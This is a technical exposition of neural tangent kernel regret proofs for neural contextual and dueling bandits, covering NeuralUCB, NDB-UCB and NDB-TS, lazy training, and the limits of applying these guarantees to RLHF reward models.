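# Neural Tangent Kernel Regret Guarantees for Neural Contextual and Dueling Bandits

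## Bandits, preference feedback and the linearised network

A contextual bandit is a model of repeated choice under partial feedback. In each of T rounds, a learner sees K options, or arms, each described by a feature vector. The learner picks one arm and observes a noisy reward for that arm only. Online recommendation, advertising and web search all fit this model, and in each the learner has to earn reward while still finding out which arms are good.

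Neural bandit algorithms predict rewards with a neural network. NeuralUCB adds a bonus for uncertainty to each prediction, while NeuralTS draws a random value around it, and both then pick the arm with the highest result. They were among the first algorithms with a proof that regret, the reward lost to bad choices, grows only as the square root of the number of rounds T. Later algorithms extend this result to learners that see only comparisons between arms. The proofs rely on the approximation that a very wide network, trained with small steps, behaves like a linear model whose features are fixed by the random initial weights. Most of the remaining steps come from the theory of linear bandits.

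### Regret, with rewards and with duels

Zhou, Li and Gu (2020), who introduced NeuralUCB in *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration*, write the reward of an arm with features x as h(x) + ξ. Here h is an unknown function with values between 0 and 1, and ξ is noise with mean zero and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. The learner's regret compares the arm it chose in round t, x_t, with the best arm on offer in that round, x_t*:

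R_T = Σ_t [h(x_t*) − h(x_t)]

A learner loses at most 1 per round, so R_T never exceeds T. An upper bound on regret is therefore informative only when it is below T. If the bound grows like √T, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

People often find it easier to compare two films than to score either one. In a contextual dueling bandit the learner picks two arms per round and sees only which of them the user preferred. Verma, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Dueling Bandits*, assume the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, in which each arm still has a hidden reward h(x) and the chance that the first arm wins depends on the difference:

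P(x₁ beats x₂) = μ(h(x₁) − h(x₂)), with μ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

(Verma and colleagues write f for the reward and h for the network, the reverse of the notation here.) The better arm wins 73% of the time when the reward gap is 1 and 88% when it is 2. Adding the same constant to every reward changes no probability, so a learner can recover only the differences between rewards.

The function μ is the link function. Its smallest slope over the possible reward differences, κ_μ, measures how informative a comparison is in the worst case. Verma and colleagues assume rewards between −1 and 1, so the largest gap is 2 and κ_μ is about 0.105. At a gap of 10, the slope would be about 0.00005. The better arm would win almost every time, and the outcome would hardly depend on whether the gap was 10 or 12.

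When the learner chooses two arms per round, there are two natural kinds of regret. Average regret is the value of the best arm minus the mean value of the pair, h(x*) − (h(x₁) + h(x₂))/2. Weak regret is the value of the best arm minus that of the better arm in the pair, h(x*) − max{h(x₁), h(x₂)}. For example, if the best arm has value 0.9 and the learner chooses arms with values 0.9 and 0.5, the average regret is 0.2 and the weak regret is 0. Weak regret never exceeds average regret, so an upper bound on average regret also applies to weak regret. Low average regret is harder to achieve because the learner must eventually choose the best arm for both positions.

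### The linear bandit recipe

Suppose for now that the reward is linear in known features, so h(x) = ⟨φ(x), θ*⟩, where φ maps each arm x to a d-dimensional vector of norm at most 1 and θ* is an unknown vector of norm at most S. The standard algorithm estimates θ*, bounds the estimation error, and picks the arm with the highest reward possible within that bound.

The estimate comes from ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty λ on long parameter vectors. Writing φ_s for the features of the arm chosen in round s and r_s for its reward,

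V_t = λI + Σ_s φ_s φ_sᵀ and θ̂_t = V_t⁻¹ Σ_s φ_s r_s

The matrix V_t records how much data the learner has in each direction of feature space. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true vector lies in an ellipsoid around the estimate,

‖θ̂_t − θ*‖_{V_t} ≤ β_t = ν √(2 log( det(V_t)^½ det(λI)^(−½) / δ )) + √λ S

where ‖v‖_V means √(vᵀVv) and ν is the noise level. The ellipsoid is thin in directions the learner has tried often and wide in the others. *Regret Bound Balancing and Elimination for Model Selection in Bandits and RL* (2020) states the radius in this form, and *Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2026) still relies on the same inequality with λ = 1.

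The proof must account for dependence between rounds, since an unlucky reward in round 3 can change which arm the learner picks in round 4. In *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011) fix a direction, subtract a correction for the amount of data from the accumulated noise in that direction, and show that the exponential of the result has expected value at most 1. They then average this exponential over random Gaussian directions. The average has a closed form, which contains the two determinants in β_t, and Markov's inequality turns the bound on its mean into the probability statement.

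The choice of arm is optimistic. The learner takes the x with the largest value of

⟨φ(x), θ̂_{t−1}⟩ + β_{t−1} ‖φ(x)‖_{V_{t−1}⁻¹}

The second term is an exploration bonus, which is large for arms unlike those already tried. As long as θ* lies in the ellipsoid, each arm's score is at least its true reward. The chosen arm has the highest score, so its score is at least the best arm's true reward. The loss in round t is then at most the chosen arm's score minus its true reward, which is at most 2β_{t−1}‖φ_t‖_{V_{t−1}⁻¹}, twice the bonus.

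It remains to add up the bonuses. Each new observation multiplies det(V) by 1 + ‖φ_t‖²_{V_{t−1}⁻¹}, so a learner that keeps choosing arms with large bonuses must also keep inflating the determinant. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues derive from this that

Σ_t min(‖φ_t‖²_{V_{t−1}⁻¹}, 1) ≤ 2 log( det V_T / det λI ) ≤ 2d log(1 + T/(dλ))

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality converts this bound on squares into a bound on the sum, which is of order √(dT) up to logarithms. The radius β_T contributes another factor of order √d, so the product is of order d√T, again up to logarithms. *Linear Bandits with Feature Feedback* (2019) gives the same rate for the theorem, omitting constants and logarithms.

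The dimension d enters only in the last inequality, where it gives a crude upper bound on a log-determinant. The neural proofs use the fact that, before this step, the radius of the ellipsoid and the sum of the bonuses both depend on log det V_T.

### From p parameters to a fixed kernel

A neural network f(x;θ) is not linear in its parameters θ, but near any starting point θ₀ it has a linear approximation:

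f(x;θ) ≈ f(x;θ₀) + ⟨g(x;θ₀), θ − θ₀⟩

where g is the gradient of f with respect to the parameters. Zhou and colleagues pair the initial weights so that their contributions cancel and f(x;θ₀) is exactly zero on every context. What is left is a linear model with feature vector g(x;θ₀)/√m, where m is the width of the hidden layers, and with unknown parameter √m(θ − θ₀). These gradient features depend on x in a complicated, nonlinear way. They do not depend on anything the learner later observes, so the linear recipe applies to them as it stands.

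Taken literally, though, the recipe gives a useless regret bound, because the feature vector has one entry for each of the p parameters. In their synthetic experiments, Zhou and colleagues run a small network with 20 inputs and 20 hidden units, so p = 420, for T = 10,000 rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is p√T = 42,000, more than four times the maximum possible regret when rewards lie between 0 and 1. For this fixed network, the bound would drop below T only after 420² = 176,400 rounds. In the theory, more rounds do not help, because the proofs need a width m that grows as a power of T. For networks with more than one hidden layer, p grows like m², so p√T stays above T.

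The analysis can avoid counting parameters by comparing inputs with each other. The tangent kernel is the inner product of two inputs' gradient features, and it measures how much a training step on one input changes the prediction at the other. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) showed in *Neural Tangent Kernel* that at finite width this kernel is random at initialisation and varies during training, but in the limit of infinite width it converges to a fixed formula and stays constant. This limit is called the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. As the layers widen, each hidden unit changes less, but there are so many units that their small changes together still fit the data.

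That theorem assumes a smooth activation function, whereas the bandit papers use ReLU, max(z, 0), which has a kink at zero. Jacot and colleagues doubt that smoothness is essential. The theorem also holds the data set and the training time fixed while the width goes to infinity. A bandit's data set grows with every round, so a bandit proof needs a version for finite networks that specifies how the width must depend on T.

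Let H be the matrix of NTK values between all TK contexts that appear over the T rounds. If Φ is the matrix with the gradient features of those contexts as its columns, then ΦΦᵀ, which is p by p, and ΦᵀΦ, which is TK by TK, have the same nonzero eigenvalues. Hence det(I + ΦΦᵀ/λ) = det(I + ΦᵀΦ/λ), and for a wide network ΦᵀΦ is close to H. The log-determinant that drives the regret bound now makes no reference to p. Zhou and colleagues rescale it and name the result the effective dimension:

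d̃ = log det(I + H/λ) / log(1 + TK/λ)

d̃ counts the directions in which the contexts differ appreciably under the kernel. An eigenvalue of H far below λ adds almost nothing to the numerator. The denominator is the most that a single direction can contribute to the numerator when the feature vectors have length 1. For example, if all TK vectors coincide, H has one nonzero eigenvalue, TK, and d̃ = 1.

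With T = 10,000, K = 4 and λ = 1, d̃ is about 14 if the feature vectors spread evenly over 20 directions and about 2,600 if all 40,000 are mutually orthogonal. Zhou and colleagues prove that d̃ never exceeds the dimension of the feature space, and their regret bound is of order d̃√T, compared with p√T for the naive bound. The tightness of their bound therefore depends on how fast the eigenvalues of H decay, and both the contexts and the kernel affect that rate. Verma and colleagues define d̃ from differences between pairs of arms and omit the logarithm in the denominator, so values from the two papers are not comparable.

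### When a network stays linear: a two-parameter example

Everything after the linear approximation assumes that θ stays close enough to θ₀ for the approximation to hold throughout training. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) calls this lazy training, where the network's path under gradient descent stays near the path its linearised version would take. The alternative is feature learning, in which the gradient features change substantially to suit the task. The literature also calls the two regimes "kernel" and "rich".

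A network with one input, one hidden unit and no activation function can show both. It computes f(x) = a·b·x, starts at a = 1 and b = 0, and trains on the target 4x by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The gradient of f in (a, b) is (bx, ax), so the kernel between x and x′ is (a² + b²)xx′, and its coefficient a² + b² starts at 1.

The linearised network here is simply b·x, since at the starting point a small change in a has no effect on the output. It fits the target by moving b to 4 and leaving a at 1. The real network does something else. Gradient flow changes a at a rate proportional to b and b at a rate proportional to a, with the same factor in both, so a² − b² keeps its initial value of 1. Training ends when ab = 4, and at that point

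(a² + b²)² = (a² − b²)² + 4(ab)² = 1 + 64 = 65

The kernel coefficient has grown from 1 to √65, about 8.06, with a near 2.13 and b near 1.88. A learner still using the initial kernel would underestimate the network's response to new data by a factor of about eight.

Multiplying the output by 100, with everything else unchanged, gives f(x) = 100·a·b·x. The product ab now has to reach only 0.04 to fit the same target just as well. The kernel's final coefficient is √(1 + 4·0.04²), or about 1.003, times its starting value, a change of 0.3%.

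Chizat and colleagues give a number, computed at initialisation, that predicts the difference. For squared loss it is the distance from the initial output to the target, times the second derivative of the network in its parameters, divided by the square of the first derivative. Training is lazy when this number is far below 1, and for a network that starts at zero output, multiplying the output by α divides it by α. Xu and Ziyin (2024), in *Three Mechanisms of Feature Learning in a Linear Network*, solve the training of such linear networks exactly for one-dimensional data. They split the squared speed of learning into a term that depends on the target, which marks feature learning, and a term that depends on the initial weights, which marks the kernel regime. The toy network gives these values:

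| | f = a·b·x | f = 100·a·b·x |
|---|---|---|
| Final a and b | 2.13 and 1.88 | 1.0008 and 0.040 |
| Growth of a² + b² from 1 | to 8.06 | to 1.003 |
| Rotation of the gradient | 41° | 2.3° |
| Number of Chizat and colleagues at the start | 4 | 0.04 |
| Target term against initial-weight term (Xu and Ziyin) | 16 against 0.25 | 160,000 against 25 million |

A larger starting weight has the same effect as a larger output. If the unscaled network starts at a = 10 and b = 0, the coefficient goes from 100 to √(100² + 64), about 100.3, which is the same 0.3% increase. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) found in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* that the scale of the initial weights also controls the change of regime in deeper linear models and nonlinear networks. According to the survey of earlier work in *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics* (2025), other properties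 of the initial weights also matter, including the balance between layers and the effective rank.

With a single input, the kernel can change only in size. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, study the same network with a vector of inputs, f(x) = a·wᵀx, where the kernel can also change shape. Suppose the two inputs are uncorrelated and of equal size, the target is 4x₁, and training starts at a = 1 and w = 0. The kernel's coefficients start at 1 for both inputs and end at about 8.06 for x₁ and 4.53 for x₂, so the trained network generalises more readily along x₁, the only input that affects the target. This is mild feature learning, with a change of shape of about 0.04 on the 0-to-1 scale that Kunin and colleagues use. In a bandit, the gradients also determine the exploration bonus, so a change in the kernel alters which arms the algorithm treats as uncertain.

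### Width, scaling and the price of laziness

Width cannot be the whole explanation for lazy training, because multiplying the output by a factor is enough to make even a two-parameter network lazy. For a two-layer network of width m whose output is multiplied by α(m), Chizat and colleagues bound their number, which is small when training is lazy, by a quantity of order 1/√m + 1/(m·α(m)). With α(m) = 1/√m, this bound goes to zero as the network widens, and training becomes lazy. With α(m) = 1/m, the second term stays constant, and a network of any width can keep learning features. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) also concludes that lazy training is a by-product of how one parametrises the network, and that other infinite-width limits can outperform the lazy one.

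NeuralUCB is in the lazy regime by this criterion. Its two-layer version multiplies the output by √m and draws weights of typical size 1/√m in both layers, which makes α(m) proportional to 1/√m. This scaling lets the regret proof work as m grows. The bound of Chizat and colleagues assumes a smooth activation, so it is only a guide for ReLU.

Lazy training can reduce accuracy. Chizat and colleagues trained a widened VGG-11, a common convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs. It reached 89.7% test accuracy with ordinary training and 61.7% in the lazy regime. Missing features may not explain the whole gap, since the lazy network fitted only 61.0% of its training images, which they attribute to a badly conditioned linear problem. They also cite a specially designed linearised network that reached 77.4%, still well below the ordinary network's accuracy.

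Zhou and colleagues also describe a variant of NeuralUCB, called NeuralUCB₀, that never trains the network and instead runs ridge regression on the gradient features at initialisation. Its regret bound is comparable to NeuralUCB's, but they expected the trained network to do better, and in their experiments it did. The theory doesn't account for this benefit from training. In their conclusion, they acknowledge that the NTK has limits and leave an analysis beyond it to future work.

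Anyone relying on these guarantees needs to know whether the conditions that keep a network close to its linearisation hold at the widths and step sizes people use. If they fail because the network is learning features, the next question is how much of the √T guarantee is left.

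## The regret proofs for neural dueling bandits

Verma and colleagues extended neural bandits to preference feedback with two algorithms. NDB-UCB explores with an optimistic bonus, and NDB-TS with Thompson sampling, which picks the arm that looks best when rewards are sampled at random according to the learner's uncertainty. Both have regret bounds of order √T, proved using the linearised network. Replacing rewards with comparisons changes the training loss, the choice of arms and the constants in the bound.

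### How the algorithms choose a pair

Before each round, the algorithm trains its network on all earlier comparisons. Let y_s be 1 if the first arm won in round s and 0 otherwise, and let Δf_s(θ) = f(x_{s,1};θ) − f(x_{s,2};θ) be the reward difference that the network predicts for that pair. The training loss is

L_t(θ) = −(1/m) Σ_{s<t} [ y_s log μ(Δf_s(θ)) + (1 − y_s) log μ(−Δf_s(θ)) ] + (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖²

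The sum is the cross-entropy between the outcomes and the Bradley-Terry-Luce probabilities, and the last term penalises movement away from the initial weights. The network scores each arm separately, but the loss depends only on differences between scores, so training can produce a score for every arm from pairwise comparisons alone.

The first arm of the new pair is the greedy choice, the x with the largest f(x;θ_t). The second arm maximises the prediction plus a bonus:

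x_{t,2} = argmax_x [ f(x;θ_t) + ν_T σ_{t−1}(x, x_{t,1}) ]

Here ν_T is a constant and σ measures the learner's uncertainty about the difference between x and the first arm. Writing z_s = g(x_{s,1};θ₀) − g(x_{s,2};θ₀) for the gradient difference of the pair played in round s,

V_{t−1} = (λ/κ_μ) I + (1/m) Σ_{s<t} z_s z_sᵀ

σ²_{t−1}(x, x′) = (λ/κ_μ) ‖(g(x;θ₀) − g(x′;θ₀))/√m‖²_{V_{t−1}⁻¹}

V now records the directions along which the learner has compared arms. A learner that has often compared A with B and C with D may still know little about how A compares with C, in which case σ(A, C) is large.

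NDB-TS chooses its first arm in the same way. For the second arm, it draws a normal sample for each arm x, with mean f(x;θ_t) − f(x_{t,1};θ_t) and standard deviation ν_T σ_{t−1}(x, x_{t,1}), and picks the arm with the highest sample. Both algorithms need only K − 1 uncertainty values per round, while a search over all pairs would need K(K − 1)/2.

The first arm has no uncertainty relative to itself, so its bonus is zero. If no other arm's optimistic score exceeds the first arm's prediction, NDB-UCB compares the first arm with itself. If the confidence bound below holds, this happens only when the first arm is the best available, up to the network's approximation error. Such a duel adds almost no regret but provides no information, so Verma and colleagues leave it out of the training data.

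### The error bound and the regret bounds

Theorem 1 of the paper bounds the error in the predicted reward differences. With probability at least 1 − δ, every pair of arms on offer in every round up to T satisfies

|[h(x) − h(x′)] − [f(x;θ_t) − f(x′;θ_t)]| ≤ ν_T σ_{t−1}(x, x′) + 2ε_{m,t}

with

ν_T σ_{t−1}(x, x′) = (β_T + S√(λ/κ_μ) + 1) · ‖(g(x;θ₀) − g(x′;θ₀))/√m‖_{V_{t−1}⁻¹}

β_T = (1/κ_μ) √(d̃ + 2 log(1/δ))

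The reward norm S is an upper bound on √(2hᵀH⁻¹h), where the vector h lists the true rewards of all TK contexts. It is large when the reward is hard to express in the kernel.

The term ε_{m,t} is the error from treating the network as linear. It shrinks like m^(−1/6), up to a logarithmic factor, and the theorem assumes the width m is large enough to make it of order 1/T. The paper gives ε_{m,t} a factor of (t/λ)^(4/3), although its own bound on the parameters' movement yields (t/λ)^(2/3). This slip leaves the bound valid but looser, and raises the required width from about T¹⁰ to order T¹⁴.

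The remaining conditions come from earlier neural bandit papers. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix H is at least λ₀ > 0, and each context vector has length 1 and two identical halves. Requiring identical halves loses no generality, because we can append a copy of any context vector to itself and rescale the result.

Theorem 2 bounds the average regret of NDB-UCB. If λ > κ_μ and c₀ is an upper bound on ‖g(x;θ₀) − g(x′;θ₀)‖²/m, then with probability at least 1 − δ

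R_T ≤ (3/2)(β_T + S√(λ/κ_μ) + 1) √(2c₀ d̃ T) + 1

which is of order (√d̃/κ_μ + S√(λ/κ_μ)) √(d̃T) up to logarithms. Theorem 3 gives the same order for NDB-TS.

The step from Theorem 1 to Theorem 2 explains why the algorithm picks one arm greedily and the other optimistically. Let w = ν_T σ_{t−1}(x₁, x₂) be the bonus for the chosen pair, and ignore ε. Two inequalities follow from Theorem 1:

h(x*) − h(x₁) ≤ f(x*) − f(x₁) + ν_T σ_{t−1}(x*, x₁) ≤ f(x₂) − f(x₁) + w

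h(x₁) − h(x₂) ≤ f(x₁) − f(x₂) + w

The second half of the top line holds because x₂ has the highest optimistic score. Twice the average regret equals 2[h(x*) − h(x₁)] + [h(x₁) − h(x₂)], so it is at most f(x₂) − f(x₁) + 3w. Since x₁ has the highest prediction, f(x₂) − f(x₁) is at most zero, and the regret of the round is at most 3w/2. The log-determinant argument from linear bandits then bounds the sum of the bonuses w over all rounds.

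The proof for NDB-TS has to allow for bad samples. In each round, the sample for the best arm exceeds its true lead over the first arm with probability at least 1/(4e√π), about 5%, again ignoring ε. Verma and colleagues call an arm saturated if its gap to the best arm is large compared with its uncertainty, and they show that the algorithm picks an unsaturated arm with probability at least about 5%. This bounds the expected regret of a round by a constant times the expected uncertainty of the chosen pair. With T = 10,000 and K = 5, the coefficient in this per-round bound is roughly a thousand times the 3/2 in the bound for NDB-UCB, so the two algorithms' guarantees match only in their rate.

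### Training to a zero gradient

Unlike ridge regression, the cross-entropy loss gives no explicit formula for the estimate, even for a linear model, because the parameters sit inside μ. Verma and colleagues work instead from the equation that holds where the gradient of the loss is exactly zero:

(1/m) Σ_{s<t} (μ(Δf_s(θ_t)) − y_s)(g(x_{s,1};θ_t) − g(x_{s,2};θ_t)) + λ(θ_t − θ₀) = 0

Their proof uses it in four steps.

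1. A wide network's initial gradient features can express the true reward exactly on the TK contexts. Some parameter vector θ* satisfies h(x) = ⟨g(x;θ₀), θ* − θ₀⟩ for all of them, with √m‖θ* − θ₀‖ ≤ S.
2. The trained parameters stay close to θ₀. The loss at θ₀ is at most t·log 2/m, since the untrained network gives each arm an even chance. If training ends with a loss no higher than this, the penalty term forces ‖θ_t − θ₀‖ ≤ 2√(t/(mλ)).
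3. Because the parameters hardly move, the proof can replace the gradients at θ_t with those at θ₀, and the network's outputs with their linear approximation. Both replacement errors shrink as m grows.
4. What remains is the noise y_s − μ(h(x_{s,1}) − h(x_{s,2})), which has mean zero and absolute value at most 1. The self-normalised inequality of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues bounds its accumulated effect by √(d̃ + 2 log(1/δ)). Converting differences in win probability back into differences in parameters costs a factor of 1/κ_μ.

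Step 2 requires only that training does not increase the loss, but Step 3 requires the zero gradient, which the paper assumes. The theorems do not include the step size or the number of gradient steps, whereas the analysis of NeuralUCB places conditions on both.

An approximate version of the assumption would be enough. If training stops with a leftover gradient e, the confidence radius grows by √m‖e‖/√(κ_μλ), which is at most 1 when ‖e‖ ≤ √(κ_μλ/m). The gradient at the start of training can be as large as t√c₀/(2√m), in which case training has to shrink it to a fraction 2√(κ_μλ/c₀)/t of its initial size. With κ_μ = 0.105, λ = c₀ = 1 and t = 10,000, the fraction is about 1/15,000. For the linearised loss, gradient descent with a step size of 1/2,500 is guaranteed to achieve this within about 24,000 steps. Verma and colleagues use 50 steps per retraining in their experiments.

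Step 4 has a gap as written. The paper defines κ_μ as the smallest slope of μ over the true reward differences, but the conversion depends on the slope everywhere between the true difference and the predicted one. Suppose the true difference for some pair is 2 and the linearised network predicts 10. The average slope between these points is (μ(10) − μ(2))/8, about 0.015, which is a seventh of 0.105. Step 2 does not rule out such predictions, since it allows predicted differences above 100 after 10,000 rounds with λ = c₀ = 1. Taking the smallest slope over all parameters that training could reach would repair the argument, but it would make κ_μ smaller and the bound weaker.

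### The price of lopsided comparisons

For the sigmoid, the reciprocal of the slope at a reward difference z is e^z + 2 + e^(−z). The factor 1/κ_μ in the regret bound therefore grows exponentially with the largest difference:

| Largest value entering μ | κ_μ | 1/κ_μ | 1/√κ_μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 9.5 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 150 | 12 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 22,000 | 148 |

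With rewards between −1 and 1, as the theorems assume, 1/κ_μ is 9.5. If reward differences reach 10, as they do for one of the paper's test functions, β_T grows by a factor of about 2,300 for a given d̃. The effective dimension d̃ falls, because κ_μ multiplies the kernel matrix in its definition, but the contribution of a direction with a large eigenvalue shrinks by only about log 2,300, or 7.7.

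The factor is a worst case because it uses the sigmoid's smallest slope for every comparison, including close ones, where the slope is near its maximum of 1/4. It also assumes that the learner keeps playing lopsided pairs, which a learner with low average regret cannot do.

### An effective dimension for pairs

The kernel matrix in the dueling bound is built from the gradient differences of all pairs on offer:

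d̃ = log det( I + (κ_μ/λ) H′ ), with H′ = (1/m) Σ_s Σ_{i<j} (g_{s,i} − g_{s,j})(g_{s,i} − g_{s,j})ᵀ

where g_{s,i} is the initial gradient for arm i in round s. The learner plays only one of these pairs per round. The sum over all of them serves as a bound that does not depend on its choices.

Verma and colleagues expect this d̃ to be larger than the one for numeric rewards, since it sums over more vectors. The number of pairs overstates the effect, because differences between K arms span no new directions. In each round,

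Σ_{i<j} (g_i − g_j)(g_i − g_j)ᵀ = K Σ_i g_i g_iᵀ − (Σ_i g_i)(Σ_i g_i)ᵀ

so going from arms to pairs multiplies the matrix by at most K, and whatever the arms have in common drops out. The definition also multiplies it by κ_μ. With κ_μ = 0.105 and nine arms or fewer, the product κ_μK is below 1, and the dueling d̃ is then no larger than log det(I + H/λ), the numerator of Zhou and colleagues' definition, for a wide network. The missing denominator matters more to the printed values. It would divide d̃ by about 11 for T = 10,000, K = 5 and λ = 1.

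The leading term of the regret bound is of order d̃√T/κ_μ, so the bound grows more slowly than T only if d̃ grows more slowly than √T. Verma and colleagues assume this and liken it to an eigenvalue condition in earlier work on linear dueling bandits. S must also stay bounded as contexts accumulate. The theorems prove neither of these conditions on the contexts, the reward and the kernel.

### A better dependence on the slope

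Verma and colleagues also study a simpler problem in which the learner picks one arm and observes whether a binary outcome, such as a click, occurs, which it does with probability μ(h(x)). Their algorithm, NCBF-UCB, has a regret bound of order d̃√T/κ_μ. Bae and Lee (2026), in *Neural Logistic Bandits*, improve on this bound for the same kind of feedback. Bae and Lee's κ is the reciprocal of κ_μ, so their formulas are written here in terms of κ_μ.

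The improvement comes from keeping track of how noisy each observation is. The proof for NCBF-UCB gives every observation equal weight in V and then corrects for the flattest slope. Bae and Lee weight each observation by its own slope:

H_t = λI + Σ_s μ′(⟨φ_s, θ*⟩) φ_s φ_sᵀ

For a binary outcome, this slope equals the variance, so a concentration inequality that uses the variance can bound the noise in the geometry of H_t without a worst-case correction. Earlier work on logistic bandits had such an inequality, but it depended explicitly on the number of features, which for a neural network is the number of parameters, p. Bae and Lee avoid this by tracking a single number, the size of the accumulated noise relative to H_t, instead of a p-dimensional vector. Their bound depends on log det H_t, and through it on the effective dimension.

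Bae and Lee's first algorithm, NeuralLog-UCB-1, has regret of order d̃√(T/κ_μ). If h(x) ranges up to 5 in absolute value, the factor from the slope falls from 150 to 12. Their second, NeuralLog-UCB-2, puts the network's variance estimates into the matrix and reaches order d̃√(κ*T), where κ* is the slope at the best arms. This slope is at most 1/4, and a flatter sigmoid there now lowers the bound. This is partly because Bae and Lee measure regret as lost success probability, μ(h(x*)) − μ(h(x)), and where the sigmoid is flat, a large gap in h is a small gap in probability.

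Other constants get worse in exchange. The confidence radius in NeuralLog-UCB-1 contains the factor 1 + √L·S + L·S², whereas in Verma and colleagues' radius S appears only in an added term. The kernel conditions also remain, including a positive smallest eigenvalue and a sufficiently large width. However, Bae and Lee define their slope constant over a set of parameters as well as a set of arms, as the conversion step requires, and they specify gradient descent with a fixed number of steps.

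They do not analyse duels, but a similar result looks plausible in that setting. Both arms of the pair should converge on the best arm, where the reward difference is zero and the slope of the logistic function is 1/4. The worst-case slope might then disappear from the leading term of the regret bound.

### Exploring with the last layer

NDB-UCB needs a matrix with one row and one column per network parameter. Even a network with 5 inputs and two hidden layers of 50 units has 2,800 weights, so its matrix has 7.8 million entries. In *Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration*, Oh, Park and Paik (2025) train the whole network but compute uncertainty only from its last layer. That layer has as many inputs as the context has dimensions, d, so the matrix is d by d, or 5 by 5 in this example. These inputs are features from the trained network and change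 over the rounds, unlike the fixed gradients in NDB-UCB.

The method assumes that the reward has the form h(x) = ⟨θ*, φ*(x)⟩, where φ* is an unknown map from d dimensions to d dimensions. This form alone excludes no reward function, because φ*(x) can have h(x) as its first coordinate and θ* can pick that coordinate out. The restriction comes from the conditions that tie φ* to features the network can produce. Oh and colleagues take their standard assumptions from earlier work on last-layer exploration.

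Even when exploration is restricted to one layer, the estimate has no closed form, because the parameters are still inside μ. Oh and colleagues attribute the extreme width in Verma and colleagues' theorem to this lack of a closed form, which leaves the proof without a bound on the estimate that is constant over time. They obtain such a bound iteratively, using a crude bound to derive a tighter one. This lowers the required width to order T⁶, which still grows with the number of rounds.

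The algorithm also weights each past comparison by the inverse of its estimated variance. The resulting regret bound, up to logarithms, is

d √(Σ_t σ_t²) + √(dT)

where σ_t² is the variance of the outcome in round t. (The paper's introduction prints d√T as its second term, which would remove any gain over the unweighted version's d√T.) When many comparisons are lopsided, Σσ_t² can be far below T.

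A successful learner cannot stay in that situation. The average regret of a round is at least half the reward difference between the two arms it plays, and under the Bradley-Terry-Luce model the variance falls short of 1/4 by at most 0.1 times that difference. Adding up the rounds gives

Σ_t σ_t² ≥ T/4 − 0.2 R_T

If R_T grows more slowly than T, the sum approaches T/4 and the first term of the bound approaches (d/2)√T. Knowing the variances can therefore improve the bound by a constant factor in the long run, but not its rate. The weighting is also statistically debatable. Oh and colleagues note that for this model the Fisher information about the reward difference equals the variance, which makes close comparisons the most informative, yet their method gives these comparisons less weight.

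### Delayed comparisons and known kernels

*Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) covers the common case where people take time to respond. Each outcome arrives after a random delay and is discarded if the delay exceeds M rounds. The learner knows the probability ρ that an outcome arrives within M rounds. The paper's algorithm, NDB-DF, chooses arms as NDB-UCB does, but in the loss it replaces y_s with y_s/ρ if the outcome has arrived and with 0 otherwise. With ρ = 0.5, a win for the first arm counts double if it arrives, and a missing outcome counts as a defeat. These errors cancel on average once M rounds have passed, provided that wins and defeats are equally likely to arrive late.

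Wang and colleagues give a simplified regret bound of order (M/(ρκ_μ)) d̃√T. A more detailed form of the same theorem divides the term in M by the width m, so delay would add almost nothing to the regret in a wide network. That seems too optimistic, because up to M recent comparisons can be missing at any time, and by the leftover-gradient calculation above they can add a term of order M/√(κ_μλ) to the confidence radius, whatever the width. Their theorem for linear rewards also has no division by m. In tests on synthetic rewards and on 29 prompt-selection tasks for a language model, NDB-DF had lower regret than variants that ignored pending outcomes or filled them in with the network's predictions.

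Pásztor, Kassraie and Krause (2024) use a kernel method instead of a network in *Bandits with Preference Feedback*. They assume that the reward lies in the function space of a known kernel and has bounded norm there. Their algorithm, MaxMinLCB, fits the reward by logistic regression in that space and chooses each pair by solving a game in which one arm is picked to do well against its strongest opponent. The regret bound is of order γ_T√T, where γ_T is a log-determinant much like d̃. The fitting problem is convex, so a solver can reach the zero-gradient point that Verma and colleagues have to assume, and the bound needs no width condition.

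In the neural proofs, the network behaves like a fixed kernel, and for a fixed kernel MaxMinLCB has a guarantee of the same kind under fewer conditions. Any advantage of the network over MaxMinLCB must therefore come from behaviour that the neural proofs exclude.

### Do the theorems certify reward models?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses from a language model, a second network called the reward model learns a reward from these comparisons, and the developer trains the language model to score highly on that reward. The reward model's training loss is essentially the cross-entropy used in NDB-UCB. Verma and colleagues conclude that Theorem 1 guarantees the quality of the reward model, and suggest using the theorem's error bound to evaluate reward models. They also propose their algorithms for choosing which responses to show people.

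The mathematical match is real, but the guarantee carries conditions that matter for this use:

- People's choices follow the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, with a single hidden reward and a known lower bound on the slope κ_μ.
- The reward model is a fully connected ReLU network on top of fixed embeddings, with a width of order T¹⁴. A reward model made by fine-tuning the language model itself falls outside the theorem.
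- Training starts from the prescribed random weights, penalises distance from them, and ends at a point where the gradient is zero.
- The kernel matrix over all the responses has a positive smallest eigenvalue, and the user can supply an upper bound S on the reward norm, which depends on the unknown reward.
- Both responses belong to the sets on offer during the T rounds. Once the developer optimises the language model against the reward model, it produces new responses, and the theorem does not cover them unless the analysis included them from the start.

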